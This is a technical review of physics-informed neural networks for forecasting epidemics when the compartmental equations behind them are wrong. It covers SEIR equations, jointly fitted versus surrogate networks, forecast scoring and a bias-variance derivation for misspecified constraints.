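# Physics-informed neural networks for epidemic forecasting when the compartmental equations are wrong

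## Compartmental equations, neural networks and forecast scores

Epidemic forecasting means estimating future cases, hospital admissions or deaths from counts that health authorities have collected. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (Lauer, Brown and Reich, 2020) divides forecasting models into mechanistic ones, which contain equations for how infection spreads, and statistical ones, which extend patterns in past counts. Statistical smoothing forecasts from the level, trend, season or correlation of past counts, without modelling transmission. A simple version uses a weighted average of past weeks' counts as the forecast, with the most weight on the latest weeks.

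A physics-informed neural network (PINN) combines the two approaches. It is a flexible function with many adjustable weights, trained to fit data while also satisfying differential equations chosen in advance. In physics those equations are often known very accurately. In epidemiology they usually come from a compartmental model, which divides a population into disease states and gives the rates of movement between them. Every such model leaves something out, for example that frightened people stay at home, that immunity fades, or that mosquitoes spread the disease. If the missing piece drives transmission, the error can carry over into the network's forecasts. How much harm this does depends on how the equations enter the network and on the benchmark the forecast has to beat.

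### The SEIR equations

The SEIR model has four compartments. Susceptible people can catch the disease, exposed people have caught it but cannot yet pass it on, infectious people can pass it on, and recovered people are immune. Write S, E, I and R for the fraction of the population in each compartment at time t, measured in days. Then

dS/dt = −βSI

dE/dt = βSI − σE

dI/dt = σE − γI

dR/dt = γI

The transmission rate β is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. The factor S reduces this number as immunity builds up. Exposed people become infectious at rate σ, so the mean latent period is 1/σ days, and infectious people recover at rate γ, so the mean infectious period is 1/γ days. For COVID-19, *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (Rama, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes a latent period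 of 3.7 days and an infectious period of 2.5 days from the literature, which gives σ ≈ 0.27 and γ = 0.4 per day. People who leave one compartment enter another, so the four fractions always sum to one. The equations ignore births and deaths from other causes, and they assume that any two people are equally likely to meet.

The basic reproduction number R0 is the expected number of infections that one infectious person causes in a fully susceptible population. That person infects β people a day for 1/γ days, so R0 = β/γ. With γ = 0.4, an R0 of 2 requires β = 0.8. The latent period does not affect R0 because it delays infections without changing their number. Rama and colleagues split the population into 16 age groups with different contact rates, and their formula for R0 also includes the dominant eigenvalue of the contact matrix, a single number that summarises how much the groups mix.

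As susceptible people become scarcer, each infectious person infects fewer others. If β and γ stay constant, the effective reproduction number is R_t = R0 × S(t), and the epidemic shrinks once R_t drops below 1. With R0 = 2, that happens when half the population has been infected. The falling number of susceptible people is the only thing in these equations that slows transmission.

No surveillance system observes S, E, I or R. To compare the model with data, the modeller has to compute counts from the hidden states. In the SEIR model infection is the only way out of S and there is no way back in, so in a population of N people

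new infections in a week = N × (S at the start of the week − S at the end).

If S falls from 0.950 to 0.938 over a week in a city of one million, 12,000 people caught the disease that week. If the health service detects a quarter of them, the model predicts 3,000 reported cases. I(t), by contrast, is the fraction of people who are infectious at one moment. In an SIRS model, immunity wanes and people return to S, so the fall in S is smaller than the number of new infections. The modeller must then add up βSI over the week instead.

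To model deaths, Rama and colleagues added one compartment for people who have died and another for deaths that the authorities have registered, with an average delay between the two. They computed weekly deaths as the weekly rise in the registered total.

### Training a network on the equations

Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017), in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)*, introduced physics-informed neural networks for problems in physics. Shaier, Raissi and Seshaiyer (2021), in *Data-driven approaches for predicting spread of infectious diseases through DINNs*, applied them to the SIR model and to models of eleven diseases.

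The network takes a time t and outputs its current estimates of S, E, I and R at that time. Before training, the weights are arbitrary, so the four curves are meaningless. The network is composed of simple operations with known derivatives, so software can use the chain rule to compute dS/dt, dE/dt, dI/dt and dR/dt at any t. This method, called automatic differentiation, gives the slopes of the network's own curves without comparing values at neighbouring times.

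The modeller then moves everything in each SEIR equation to one side. For the exposed compartment the result is

r_E(t) = dE/dt − βSI + σE,

and similarly for the other three. If the curves obey the equations, these residuals are zero. Training minimises the sum

total loss = data loss + λ × equation loss.

The data loss is the average squared difference between predicted and observed counts. The equation loss is the average of r_S² + r_E² + r_I² + r_R² over a set of times called collocation points. An optimiser repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total loss. It can also estimate the rates β, σ and γ in the same run by adjusting them along with the weights.

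Collocation points need no observations, so they are easy to add and can go anywhere. Raissi and colleagues used 100 data points and 10,000 collocation points in their demonstration on Burgers' equation, a standard test problem from fluid dynamics. They describe the equation loss as a regulariser, a term that rules out implausible curves when data are scarce, and note that without collocation points the method is an ordinary neural network.

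For forecasting, the important collocation points are those after the last observation. The data loss has no terms there, so the equations alone determine the shape of the curve, starting from whatever hidden state the network reached at the end of the data. In *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting*, Su, Lee and colleagues (2026) placed collocation points along the full window, including the forecast period, and trained on simulated outbreaks. With SIR equations and SIR data, the forecasts were accurate even when the network received only I(t). With SIRS equations and data, they were accurate when the network received all three compartments but inaccurate when it received only I(t). Forecasts can therefore fail even when the equations are correct, because several combinations of hidden states and rates fit the same observed curve.

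In one successful demonstration, Shaier and colleagues tested parameter recovery on 50 to 100 simulated points covering the compartments themselves, and restricted the search to a range around the true rates. A health department has only one series of counts and can't set such a range because it doesn't know the true rates.

The weight λ sets the penalty for departing from the equations, so a large λ keeps the curves close to them whether or not they are right. Part of any reported λ also compensates for the fact that population fractions and weekly counts differ greatly in scale, as do the two losses. Rama and colleagues (2026) chose λ = 100 for this reason. Values of λ from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

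### Jointly fitted networks and surrogate networks

Modellers use PINNs for epidemics in two ways, and the difference matters more than the shared name suggests.

A jointly fitted network trains directly on the observed outbreak, using data loss and equation loss together. Because a wrong equation enters only as a penalty, training can settle on curves that follow the counts where the equations do not fit them, without reducing the equation loss to zero. Han, Stelz and colleagues (2023) used this flexibility in *Approaching epidemiological dynamics of COVID-19 with physics-informed neural networks*. They embedded the SIR equations in a network, applied it to data simulated from a richer model with compartments for asymptomatic and dead people, and concluded that an incomplete model can approximate more complicated dynamics.

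A surrogate network is trained on solutions of the compartmental equations, without data from the outbreak. Rama, Santin and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Seasonal Influenza Epidemics with Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, built one called SIR-INN. It takes t, β and γ as inputs and is trained on numerical solutions of the SIR equations for many values of the two rates. After training, the weights stay fixed. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a sampling procedure, is then used with a few weeks of real counts to find values of β, γ and the starting time that make the network's output match the counts. This produces a thousand plausible combinations, which give a range of forecasts. The approach is more practical than joint fitting, which requires retraining the network whenever new data arrive and typically yields a single curve with no statement of uncertainty.

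The 2026 version by Rama and colleagues is larger, with 96 outputs covering six compartments in each of 16 age groups. Its training set covers 1,089 combinations of R0 and the death-reporting delay, with collocation points for every day of a year. But calibration to the London death counts can adjust only R0, the delay, and the date at which the observations begin relative to the simulated epidemic.

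Only those three numbers can vary, and whatever their values, the surrogate's output stays close to a solution of the assumed equations. Even wrong equations therefore act as a nearly hard constraint, loosened only by the network's small error in reproducing their solutions. In a jointly fitted network, the weight λ sets the balance between fitting the real counts and satisfying the equations. But a surrogate's training data are themselves solutions of the equations, so both losses favour the same curves, and lowering λ would not let the surrogate depart from wrong equations. Rama and colleagues (2025) found that reweighting the losses made no noticeable difference.

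The contrast is weaker after the last observation. A jointly fitted network has no counts there to balance against the equation penalty, so its forecast also follows the equations closely if training has gone well.

### Three ways for the model to be wrong

*Physics-guided correction for operator learning under model misspecification* (Ma, Boullé and colleagues, 2026) lists simplifications, missing effects, drifting parameters and incomplete relations as sources of wrong equations in physics and engineering. For epidemics, sorting errors by what would repair them is more useful.

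**Wrong constants** can be fixed by correcting their values. Suppose early cases grow at a rate of 0.1 per day, doubling about once a week. In the SEIR model, the early growth rate r and R0 satisfy R0 = (1 + r/σ)(1 + r/γ). With a latent period (1/σ) of 3.7 days and an infectious period (1/γ) of 2.5 days, R0 is 1.71. If the infectious period is really 5 days, R0 is 2.06. Both versions match the early growth, but the first predicts that the epidemic will start to decline once 42% of people have caught the disease, and the second predicts 51%.

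The training loss may not reveal such a mistake. McShannon and Dietrich (2026), in *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks*, trained networks on equations with a deliberately wrong coefficient. In one of their problems, fluid in a box with a moving lid, errors of 5 to 100% in the coefficient changed the solution by 26 to 71%. The loss stayed between 0.0071 and 0.0089, compared with 0.0088 for the correct coefficient, because the networks solved the wrong equation well. These physics problems had no observations inside the domain, so the result applies most directly to training a surrogate. In a jointly fitted network, the case counts provide at least a partial check.

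**Structural misspecification** is an error in the form of the equations that no choice of constants can repair. The standard epidemic example is a constant β. Millevoi, Pasetto and Ferronato (2024), in *A Physics-Informed Neural Network approach for compartmental epidemiological models*, point out that public awareness, interventions and new variants all change the transmission rate during an outbreak. If β is constant and R0 = 3, R_t in the SEIR equations cannot fall to 1 until two thirds of the population have been infected. A lockdown can bring it below 1 within weeks, while nearly everyone is still susceptible. Once the modeller has fixed the population size and the share of infections that lead to a recorded case or death, no constant β, σ and γ can reproduce both the growth before the lockdown and the early decline after it. Rama and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in London's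 first COVID-19 wave because they had deliberately left interventions out of the equations. Equations are also structurally misspecified if they hold constant a rate that drifts over time.

**Wrong model of reporting.** The transmission equations can be exactly right while the assumed link between infections and counts is wrong, as in the same study's simulated outbreaks. Rama and colleagues drew the weekly counts from a negative binomial distribution, which allows for the extra scatter of real surveillance data, but calibrated the surrogate as if the counts followed a Poisson distribution. For a week with 10,000 expected infections, the Poisson assumption implies a standard deviation of 100, while the distribution that generated the data had a standard deviation of about 1,005. Assuming too little noise makes the parameter estimates too certain. The surrogate's 90% intervals contained only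 55% of the later observations in one scenario and 32% in the other. Rama and colleagues suggest that this mismatch may be a cause, as may the fact that the intervals account for uncertainty about the parameters but not for chance in transmission.

The three kinds of error are hard to tell apart on real data. Ke, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and application of COVID-19 compartmental model using Physics-informed Neural Network*, fitted the first 310 days of the US epidemic with a relative error below 0.35% in every compartment. Their estimated rates for leaving the exposed and infectious compartments were 0.0130 and about 0.0038. If these are rates per day, they imply a latent period of 77 days and an infectious period of almost nine months, both far too long for COVID-19. The constants were most likely compensating for an error in the model's structure or in the reporting. Lauer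 and colleagues warn more generally that a good fit to past data does not guarantee even reasonable forecasts, which is why meaningful comparisons use weeks the model has not seen.

### Scoring a forecast

The forecast horizon is the time between the last observation and the week being forecast. For example, a four-week-ahead forecast from data up to week 10 is for week 14. The absolute error is |m − y|, where m is the median forecast and y is the observed count. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average absolute error over many forecasts.

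An MAE of 500 cases may be excellent in a large epidemic but useless in a small one, so it needs to be compared with a baseline's error. The persistence baseline repeats the last observed value at every horizon. Rama and colleagues (2026) also give it a range by adding randomly drawn past weekly changes. They pair each change with the same change with the opposite sign, which keeps the median near the last value. Relative error is a model's error divided by the baseline's, so a value above 1 means the model did worse than repeating the last number.

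In the simulated outbreak with R0 = 1.5, the surrogate's relative MAE fell from 0.48 at one week to 0.14 at four weeks. Relative MAE is the model's error divided by the baseline's, and the baseline's error grows quickly with the horizon while an epidemic is rising or falling. The ratio falls if the model's error grows by a smaller factor, so the drop does not show that the four-week forecasts were closer to the truth than the one-week forecasts.

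A probabilistic forecast also gives intervals, and the usual score for those is the weighted interval score (WIS), which *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting from wastewater, calls the de facto standard in the field. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, build it from the score of a single interval. Let l and u be the ends of an interval that should contain the observation with probability 1 − α. Its interval score IS is the width u − l, plus 2/α times the distance by which the observation falls outside. For an 80% interval α is 0.2, so each case of distance costs ten. With K intervals,

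WIS = [½ |y − m| + Σ (α_k/2) × IS_k] / (K + ½).

Lower scores are better, and the unit is cases. For a forecast with no spread, WIS equals the absolute error. The score is "proper", meaning that forecasters cannot improve their expected score by stating anything other than what they believe. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collects forecasts from many teams, uses 11 intervals.

A single interval shows how it behaves. Suppose last week had 1,000 cases and the forecast week turns out to have 1,700.

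| Forecast | Median | 80% interval | Absolute error | Relative error | WIS | WIS ÷ baseline's WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 1,200 | 900–1,600 | 500 | 0.71 | 280 | 0.58 |
| Narrow | 1,200 | 1,150–1,250 | 500 | 0.71 | 473 | 0.97 |
| Persistence baseline | 1,000 | 600–1,400 | 700 | 1.00 | 487 | 1.00 |

For the wide forecast, the interval score is 700 + 10 × 100 = 1,700, and the WIS is (250 + 170)/1.5 = 280. The narrow forecast has the same median and so the same absolute error, but its interval is too narrow, and the resulting penalty removes nearly all of its advantage over the baseline. If the count had been 1,220, the narrow forecast would have scored better, with a WIS of 13 against 53 for the wide forecast.

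*EpiFlow* uses "relative WIS" for a geometric mean of score ratios over all pairs of models, with a statistical model as the baseline, so its values are not interchangeable with the ratios in the last column. Bracher and colleagues advise looking at each horizon separately, because scores at long horizons vary more and can dominate an average.

Coverage is the share of observations that fall inside a forecast's stated interval. A good 90% interval contains about 90% of them. One week of forecasts gives almost no information about coverage (all three intervals in the table missed). Even over many weeks, coverage alone cannot rank models, because a wide enough interval contains every observation. In the simulations of Rama and colleagues (2026), a conventional stochastic version of the same compartmental model produced intervals that were too wide. Its 90% intervals contained every observation,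 and its 50% intervals contained 81 to 96% of them. The surrogate's intervals were too narrow.

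## The case for building fixed equations into the network

Proponents of fixed equations argue that even incomplete ones rule out most of the curves a flexible network could draw. Countless curves pass through five weekly counts, and many of them give implausible values for week six. An SIR model has only a few unknown parameters, so five counts narrow down their values a good deal.

Fixed equations should help more at longer horizons. Suppose 1% of a population catches a disease this week and infections have been doubling weekly. If that trend continues, total infections pass 100% of the population in the seventh week. The SEIR equations cannot produce this, because every infection leaves one fewer susceptible person. In *EINNs*, Rodríguez, Cui and colleagues (2023) say that statistical and machine-learning models have greatly improved forecasts one to four weeks ahead, but argue that mechanistic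 models are still better suited to longer horizons and to questions such as what would happen if schools closed. A modeller can also compare an estimated β or R0 with what is known about the disease, which is impossible with the weights of an ordinary network.

Raissi and colleagues published the journal version of their PINN work in 2019, and Shaier and colleagues followed in 2021 with Disease Informed Neural Networks. Rodríguez and colleagues then designed epidemiologically-informed neural networks (EINNs) for real surveillance data, where most compartments are unobserved. Such hybrids are still unusual in practice. In their influenza paper, Rama and colleagues cite a review of US COVID-19 modelling in which only 13% of research teams used one.

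### Few observations and hidden compartments

The evidence that equations make up for scarce data comes mainly from simulations. Shaier and colleagues simulated COVID-19 with an SIR model that also tracks deaths, then trained networks on 10, 20, 100 or 1,000 points from the simulated data. The rate estimates were much more accurate with 20 points than with 10. Two conventional fitting methods, Gauss-Newton and Nelder-Mead, needed more data to reach similar accuracy. The networks' estimates stayed within about 2% of the true rates even when the search range extended to hundreds of times those rates. With 20% random noise in the data, the errors in the three rates ranged from 1% to 13%.

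Shaier and colleagues also withheld whole compartments, giving the network the correct rates and the missing compartment's starting value. This worked for the hospitalised group in an Ebola model and for the latent and infectious groups in a tuberculosis model. It failed for the recovered group (R) in the COVID-19 model, which they attribute to R appearing in no other equation. But R is fully determined by its own equation, the known recovery rate and its starting value, so this looks like a training failure.

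In all these tests, the network had the same equations that generated the data. The one real forecast predicted 30 days of the US COVID-19 epidemic from the previous 280 days of data, with one observation for every ten days. The predicted curves followed the observed ones closely, but both showed cumulative counts, which usually change little in a month relative to their level. The test did not compare the network with a forecasting baseline or with a version without the equations. The network estimated a transmission rate of 0.0176, compared with 0.191 in the literature. Shaier and colleagues suggest that the true rates may have varied over time.

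For measles, modellers have a better way to estimate the hidden susceptible population. Without vaccination, nearly every child eventually catches the disease, so births give the inflow of susceptible people and case counts, corrected for under-reporting, give the outflow. The time-series SIR model (TSIR) uses the difference to reconstruct the susceptible population over time. In *Deep neural networks for endemic measles dynamics*, Madden, Jin and colleagues (2024) fed such estimates into a PINN. Rama and colleagues report that the combination improved both the forecasts and the estimated parameters.

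That result supports the use of mechanism, but it provides little evidence about the equation loss. The gain came from outside information about S, which suggests that the PINN's own equations had not recovered S well enough from the cases. Su and colleagues' simulations also suggest this, since their SIRS forecasts failed when the network received only I(t). The measles study compared only PINNs with and without the TSIR estimates, so it didn't test whether either would beat a simple statistical forecast.

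### Passing the equations to a network that uses other data

A standard PINN takes only time as its input and has no obvious place for mobility data, symptom surveys or hospital records, because the equations do not contain them. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore train two networks. The "time module" is a PINN with SEIRM equations, which add a compartment for deaths to the SEIR equations. Deaths are the only compartment with data. The "feature module" is a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time. For COVID-19, it takes in 13 signals, including mobility, surveys, hospital data, cases and past deaths.

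The feature module's compartments are also meant to obey the equations. Computing the equation loss requires their slopes over time, but automatic differentiation only gives slopes with respect to a network's inputs. The feature module's inputs are signals rather than time, so automatic differentiation can't provide these slopes.

The solution uses a layer inside each network. Before producing the compartments s, each network condenses its inputs into 20 intermediate numbers. Call these e in the time module and e_F in the feature module, and call the feature module's compartments s_F. By the chain rule,

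ds_F/dt = (ds_F/de_F) × (de_F/dt).

Automatic differentiation can supply the first factor but not the second. Training therefore pushes e_F towards e, and the time module's slope replaces the missing one:

ds_F/dt ≈ (ds_F/de_F) × (de/dt).

This is only an approximation, because two curves can lie close together and still have different slopes. Training has two stages. The first fits both networks to the deaths while pulling their intermediate numbers and compartments closer together. The second adds the equation loss for the feature module and adjusts only the last layers, to preserve the match between e and e_F. The feature module alone produces the forecast.

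Rodríguez and colleagues forecast weekly COVID-19 deaths for the US and 47 states from September 2020 to March 2021, and influenza-like illness in ten US regions from December 2017 to May 2018. For influenza they used SIRS equations and 14 symptom-search signals. The appendix to an earlier version of the paper, *EINNs* (2022), adds a persistence baseline and two simple regressions. In the table below, error is the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of observed values. Correlation measures whether the eight weekly forecasts rise and fall with the observations.

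| Model | COVID-19 error, weeks 1–4 | COVID-19 error, weeks 5–8 | COVID-19 correlation | Influenza error, weeks 1–4 | Influenza error, weeks 5–8 | Influenza correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EINN | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| EINN without slope matching | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| PINN alone | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 1.02 | −0.47 |
| Recurrent network alone | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 1.14 | −0.03 |
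| Equations alone | 1.36 | 3.11 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Persistence baseline | 0.62 | 0.74 | undefined | 0.69 | 1.10 | undefined |
| Autoregression (past counts only) | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.82 | −0.19 |
| Linear regression (LASSO) on the same signals | 0.66 | 0.67 | −0.18 | 0.55 | 0.80 | −0.82 |

The EINN's error in forecasting COVID-19 one to four weeks ahead is about 0.61 times that of the persistence baseline. The PINN without the extra signals does no better than persistence, and the recurrent network without equations does worse.

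The results at five to eight weeks are less favourable, although this is where the equations should help most. For COVID-19, a linear regression on the same signals has practically the same error as the EINN (0.67 against 0.66). For influenza, the EINN has the lower absolute error, but both regressions have a lower normalised squared error (0.85 and 0.88 against 1.01). The equations do seem to help predict direction at these horizons. The regressions' forecasts barely follow the observed rise and fall, or move against it. On their own, the COVID-19 equations get the direction right more often than any other model, but their predicted levels are far off.

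No ablation cleanly isolates the effect of the equations. Without slope matching, the network still learns from the PINN's compartments, so it uses the equations indirectly. The recurrent network alone doesn't use them, but it is a weak comparator for COVID-19 because its forecasts are less accurate than persistence. The Way the equations are built in also matters a great deal. When a single network predicted both the compartments and the rates, with a penalty for violating the equations, its short-term COVID-19 error was 0.81, barely better than the recurrent network's 0.86.

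*EINNs* also tested different weights on the equation losses, using four states and the national series over about two months. Raising the weight from 10 to 100 reduced the short-term error from 0.32 to 0.29, but increased the long-term error from 0.47 to 0.50 and lowered the correlation from 0.72 to 0.55. These are small differences from a small sample, but the long-term changes go against the usual argument. The main evaluation also excludes Alaska, Montana and Wyoming because the SEIRM model had trouble fitting their sparse death counts, even though equations are supposed to be most useful when data are sparse.

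### What flexible rates leave for the equations to do

The EINN's equations have a fixed form, but all four of their rates can change at every time step, so the equations are much less restrictive than they look. For example, the equation for deaths is dM/dt = μ_t I, where μ_t is the death rate among infectious people. For any rising curve of deaths and any positive curve for I, setting μ_t to (dM/dt)/I satisfies this equation exactly. Much of the constraint must therefore come from the limits added on the rates, a small penalty on jumps between consecutive values, and starting values taken from a conventional fit of the same model.

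*Physics-informed deep learning for infectious disease forecasting* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps more of the mechanism fixed. It forecasts COVID-19 cases, deaths and hospital admissions in California with nine equations, in which only the transmission rate β_t varies over time. One network outputs the nine compartments. A second outputs β_t, mobility and cumulative vaccine doses, so the data on mobility and vaccination can influence β_t through the weights the three outputs share.

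A freely varying transmission rate β_t can fit almost any course of infections, but the equations still tie the three observed series together. In them, reported cases and hospital admissions are constant fractions of the people leaving the infectious compartment, and deaths follow admissions after fixed average delays. The network must therefore fit three noisy series with one hidden epidemic, a constraint that neither a flexible rate nor the mobility data would impose. The constant fractions are a strong assumption for a period that runs from before vaccination to April 2022.

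Qian and colleagues retrained the PINN every week, starting with 17 weeks of data, and forecast one to four weeks ahead. The table gives the error relative to a naive forecast that carries past counts forward.

| Model | Cases, 1 week | Cases, 4 weeks | Deaths, 1 week | Deaths, 4 weeks | Admissions, 1 week | Admissions, 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PINN | 0.75 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
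| Network without equations | 0.91 | 1.65 | 1.32 | 1.84 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| State-space compartmental model | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Recurrent network | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1.28 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 1.03 |
| Transformer | 0.96 | 1.08 | 1.14 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 1.04 |

This is the most direct ablation in any of these studies. At four weeks, removing the equations nearly doubles the error for cases. But the network without equations takes only time as its input, so only its general smoothness determines its curve after the last observation, and almost any sensible constraint would help it. The ablation also appears to drop the second network, which uses mobility and vaccine data and affects the forecasts only through the equations. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the equations from the effect of those data. In another test, Qian and colleagues wrote mobility and vaccine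 doses directly into the formula for β_t, and the scores hardly changed.

The recurrent network and the transformer, a network that weighs all the weeks in its input against one another, are fairer comparisons because they forecast from recent counts. The PINN had a lower absolute error than both on every target in the table. But the recurrent network had the better WIS for cases at four weeks, 53,964 against 63,311, although Qian and colleagues write that the PINN consistently did better. They also set the width of the PINN's intervals using its errors over the same weeks that they scored, which no forecaster could have known in advance, so the absolute errors are better evidence than the WIS.

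The state-space model solves the same compartmental equations by conventional statistical methods and also lets transmission vary. Qian and colleagues call its performance comparable to the PINN's, which is reasonable overall, but the differences by target are large. The PINN was better for hospital admissions at every horizon, and the state-space model was much better for deaths at four weeks. The study thus gives some support to compartmental equations with a flexible transmission rate, but less to the claim that a neural network is the best way to use them. The only simple statistical comparator was the naive forecast, and an autoregression or a smoothing model would have been a harder test.

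PINNs trained on only the latest 12 or 16 weeks of data were about as accurate as those trained on the full history, but those trained on only four or eight weeks did worse. Without L2 regularisation, a standard penalty on large network weights, accuracy fell by 9% for deaths, 22% for cases and 43% for admissions, so the equations alone were evidently not enough to prevent overfitting.

### Influenza forecasts from the SIR equations alone

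SIR-INN, the surrogate network of Rama and colleagues, is a stricter test of fixed equations. It uses no mobility or search data, and β and γ stay constant during each forecast. The rates can change only between forecasts, through a weekly recalibration to the latest five counts.

Rama and colleagues used SIR-INN to forecast national rates of influenza-like illness in Italy one to four weeks ahead. The baseline came from Influcast, an Italian project that compares influenza forecasts from several teams. In 2023–24, SIR-INN's mean absolute error was 2.28 cases per 1,000 patients, against 2.68 for the baseline, and its weighted interval score (WIS) was 1.63 against 1.90. In 2024–25, its error was 1.98 against 2.54, and its WIS was 1.36 against 1.71. SIR-INN's 90% intervals were far too narrow, covering only 39% of observations in the first season and 58% in the second.

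So a very simple set of equations reduced the absolute error by 15% and 22%. However, the margin is sensitive to the assumed population size. When Rama and colleagues raised SIR-INN's effective population from one million to ten million, the WIS improved to 1.40 in the first season but worsened to 1.68 in the second, almost the same as the baseline's. They describe these differences as minor, but the differences are about as large as SIR-INN's advantage over the baseline.

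SIR-INN looks weaker beside the teams that took part in Influcast in 2023–24. The figures in that comparison differ from the direct ratios above because they are adjusted for which models forecast in the same rounds, and because the other models' scores include regional forecasts. SIR-INN's relative error was 1.03 and its relative WIS 0.98, about level with the baseline. One of the two statistical models scored 0.99 and 1.09, and the other was clearly better than SIR-INN at 0.77 and 0.85. The best and worst individual models were both mechanistic, with relative errors of 0.56 and 1.86. Transmission equations evidently do not determine a model's rank, although models with good ones can do very well.

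There is no ablation of SIR-INN without the equations, and one would hardly be possible because the network is a surrogate for them. Rama and colleagues instead replaced the network with an ordinary numerical solver for the 2024–25 season. The absolute error was 2.00 with the solver and 1.98 with the network. The network had a better WIS (1.36 against 1.49), but the solver's 90% intervals had better coverage, at 64%. The full run took 249 seconds with the network and 444 with the solver. The accuracy therefore comes mostly from the SIR model and the weekly re-estimation, and the network mainly saves time.

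Rama and colleagues also tried forecasts ten weeks ahead. In 2023–24, the 90% interval of a forecast made two weeks before the peak contained all ten later observations. In the forecasts they show from around that peak, the predicted curve was too broad and peaked up to four weeks late. These are still plausible epidemic curves, which is the benefit claimed for building in the equations. But the paper gives no baseline scores for the ten-week forecasts, so we can't tell whether they were more accurate than a simple seasonal forecast.

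### Interpreting the estimated rates

Good forecasts don't guarantee that the fitted rates behind them are right. In the California study, the PINN's forecasts were reasonably accurate, but its estimate of β_t missed the trend of a reference series that Qian and colleagues derived from official data on community transmission. They attribute the mismatch to the model having nine compartments but data for only three quantities, none of which appears in the equations that contain β_t. When they supplied up to six values from the reference series, the estimate roughly followed it.

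SIR-INN's estimates look more believable. In both Italian seasons, β was close to 0.30 per day and γ close to 0.27, which gives an R0 of about 1.13 and an infectious period of just under four days. These values are typical for seasonal influenza, and the estimated R_t fell below 1 at about the time cases peaked. However, Rama and colleagues restricted β to between 0.12 and 0.45 and γ to between 0.08 and 0.4. The midpoints of those ranges are about 0.29 and 0.24, close to the estimates, so the choice of ranges may partly explain why the estimates look typical. They advise reading the rates as local approximations for each five-week window, not as constants for the whole season.

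## How a wrong equation biases the forecast

If the equations are wrong, fitting a network jointly to the counts and the equations produces a compromise between the two. For the SEIR equations, finding that compromise requires a numerical search, because the infection term βSI multiplies two unknowns. For a linear equation, a few lines of algebra give the fitted curve and its error exactly.

### The bias in a linear case

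Let y be a list of observed daily values, for example the logarithms of daily case counts, and let x* be the true values. Each observation is the truth plus random noise with mean zero and variance s². The assumed equation is Lx = 0, where the matrix L computes the equation's residual on each day. The estimate x̂ is the list x that minimises

|y − x|² + λ|Lx|².

Setting the derivative to zero gives (Id + λLᵀL)x̂ = y, where Id is the identity matrix and Lᵀ is the transpose of L. Hence

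x̂ = (Id + λLᵀL)⁻¹y.

The noise averages out over many repetitions, so the average estimate is the same expression with x* in place of y. Subtracting x* leaves

bias = −λ(Id + λLᵀL)⁻¹LᵀLx*.

For any positive λ, the estimate is unbiased only if the true curve obeys the assumed equation. An inverse matrix never turns a nonzero vector into zero, so the bias is zero only if LᵀLx* = 0. Multiplying on the left by x*ᵀ gives |Lx*|² = 0, and hence Lx* = 0, which is the assumed equation.

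To see the role of λ, split the curve into patterns. Because LᵀL is symmetric, any list of daily values is a sum of perpendicular patterns, each with a number d ≥ 0 that measures how strongly it violates the equation. Patterns with d = 0 solve the equation, and the estimate keeps them as they appear in the data. It multiplies every other pattern by 1/(1 + λd). If the true curve contains such a pattern with amplitude c, the estimated amplitude has

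variance = s²/(1 + λd)² and squared bias = c²(λd)²/(1 + λd)².

In the table, s = 1. In the "wrong" columns, c = 2, so the true departure from the equation is twice the typical noise.

| λd | Variance | Squared bias, equation wrong | Total error, equation right | Total error, equation wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
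| 9 | 0.01 | 3.24 | 0.01 | 3.25 |
| very large | 0 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |

A larger λ always lowers the variance, and it raises the bias only when the equation is wrong. A small weight on a wrong equation still helps (0.80 against 1.00). This holds for any linear equation, because near λ = 0 the variance falls in proportion to λ while the squared bias grows in proportion to λ². A very large λ forces the curve to solve the equation exactly, much as a surrogate network does. For this pattern, enforcing the equation exactly is better than using no equation only if the departure c is smaller than the noise s.

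Otchere and Shields (2026), in *Effective Dimensionality as an Operator Invariant for Physics-Preserving Constraint Adaptation*, derive the same trade-off for neural networks by treating the network as linear near its best weights. The squared bias again grows as λ² at first and then levels off. The best λ is infinite when the data are very noisy and the equation is only slightly wrong, and finite when the data are precise and the equation is clearly wrong. They regard the formula as a theoretical tool, since computing the best λ would require knowing how wrong the equation is.

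All this supports the argument that an incomplete equation can be better than none, at least for estimating the curve on days with data.

### Smoothing as an equation

The derivation does not require L to describe an epidemic. Suppose L computes second differences, x_{i+1} − 2x_i + x_{i−1}, which measure how much the slope changes from one day to the next. Minimising the same objective now produces a curve that stays close to the data and bends as little as possible. A smoothing spline is the continuous version, with the squared second derivative as the penalty, and it has the same bias formula. The spline tends to flatten bends in the true curve, and a larger λ flattens them more.

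So smoothing also assumes an equation, d²x/dt² = 0, whose solutions are straight lines. If x is the logarithm of the case count, a straight line means exponential growth or decline. The SEIR model with constant rates behaves nearly the same way early in an epidemic, while almost everyone is still susceptible.

With first differences instead of second differences, the assumed equation is dx/dt = 0, so the fitted curve stays flat after the last observation. As λ approaches zero, the level of that flat section approaches the last observed value, so the persistence baseline is also a forecast from an assumed equation.

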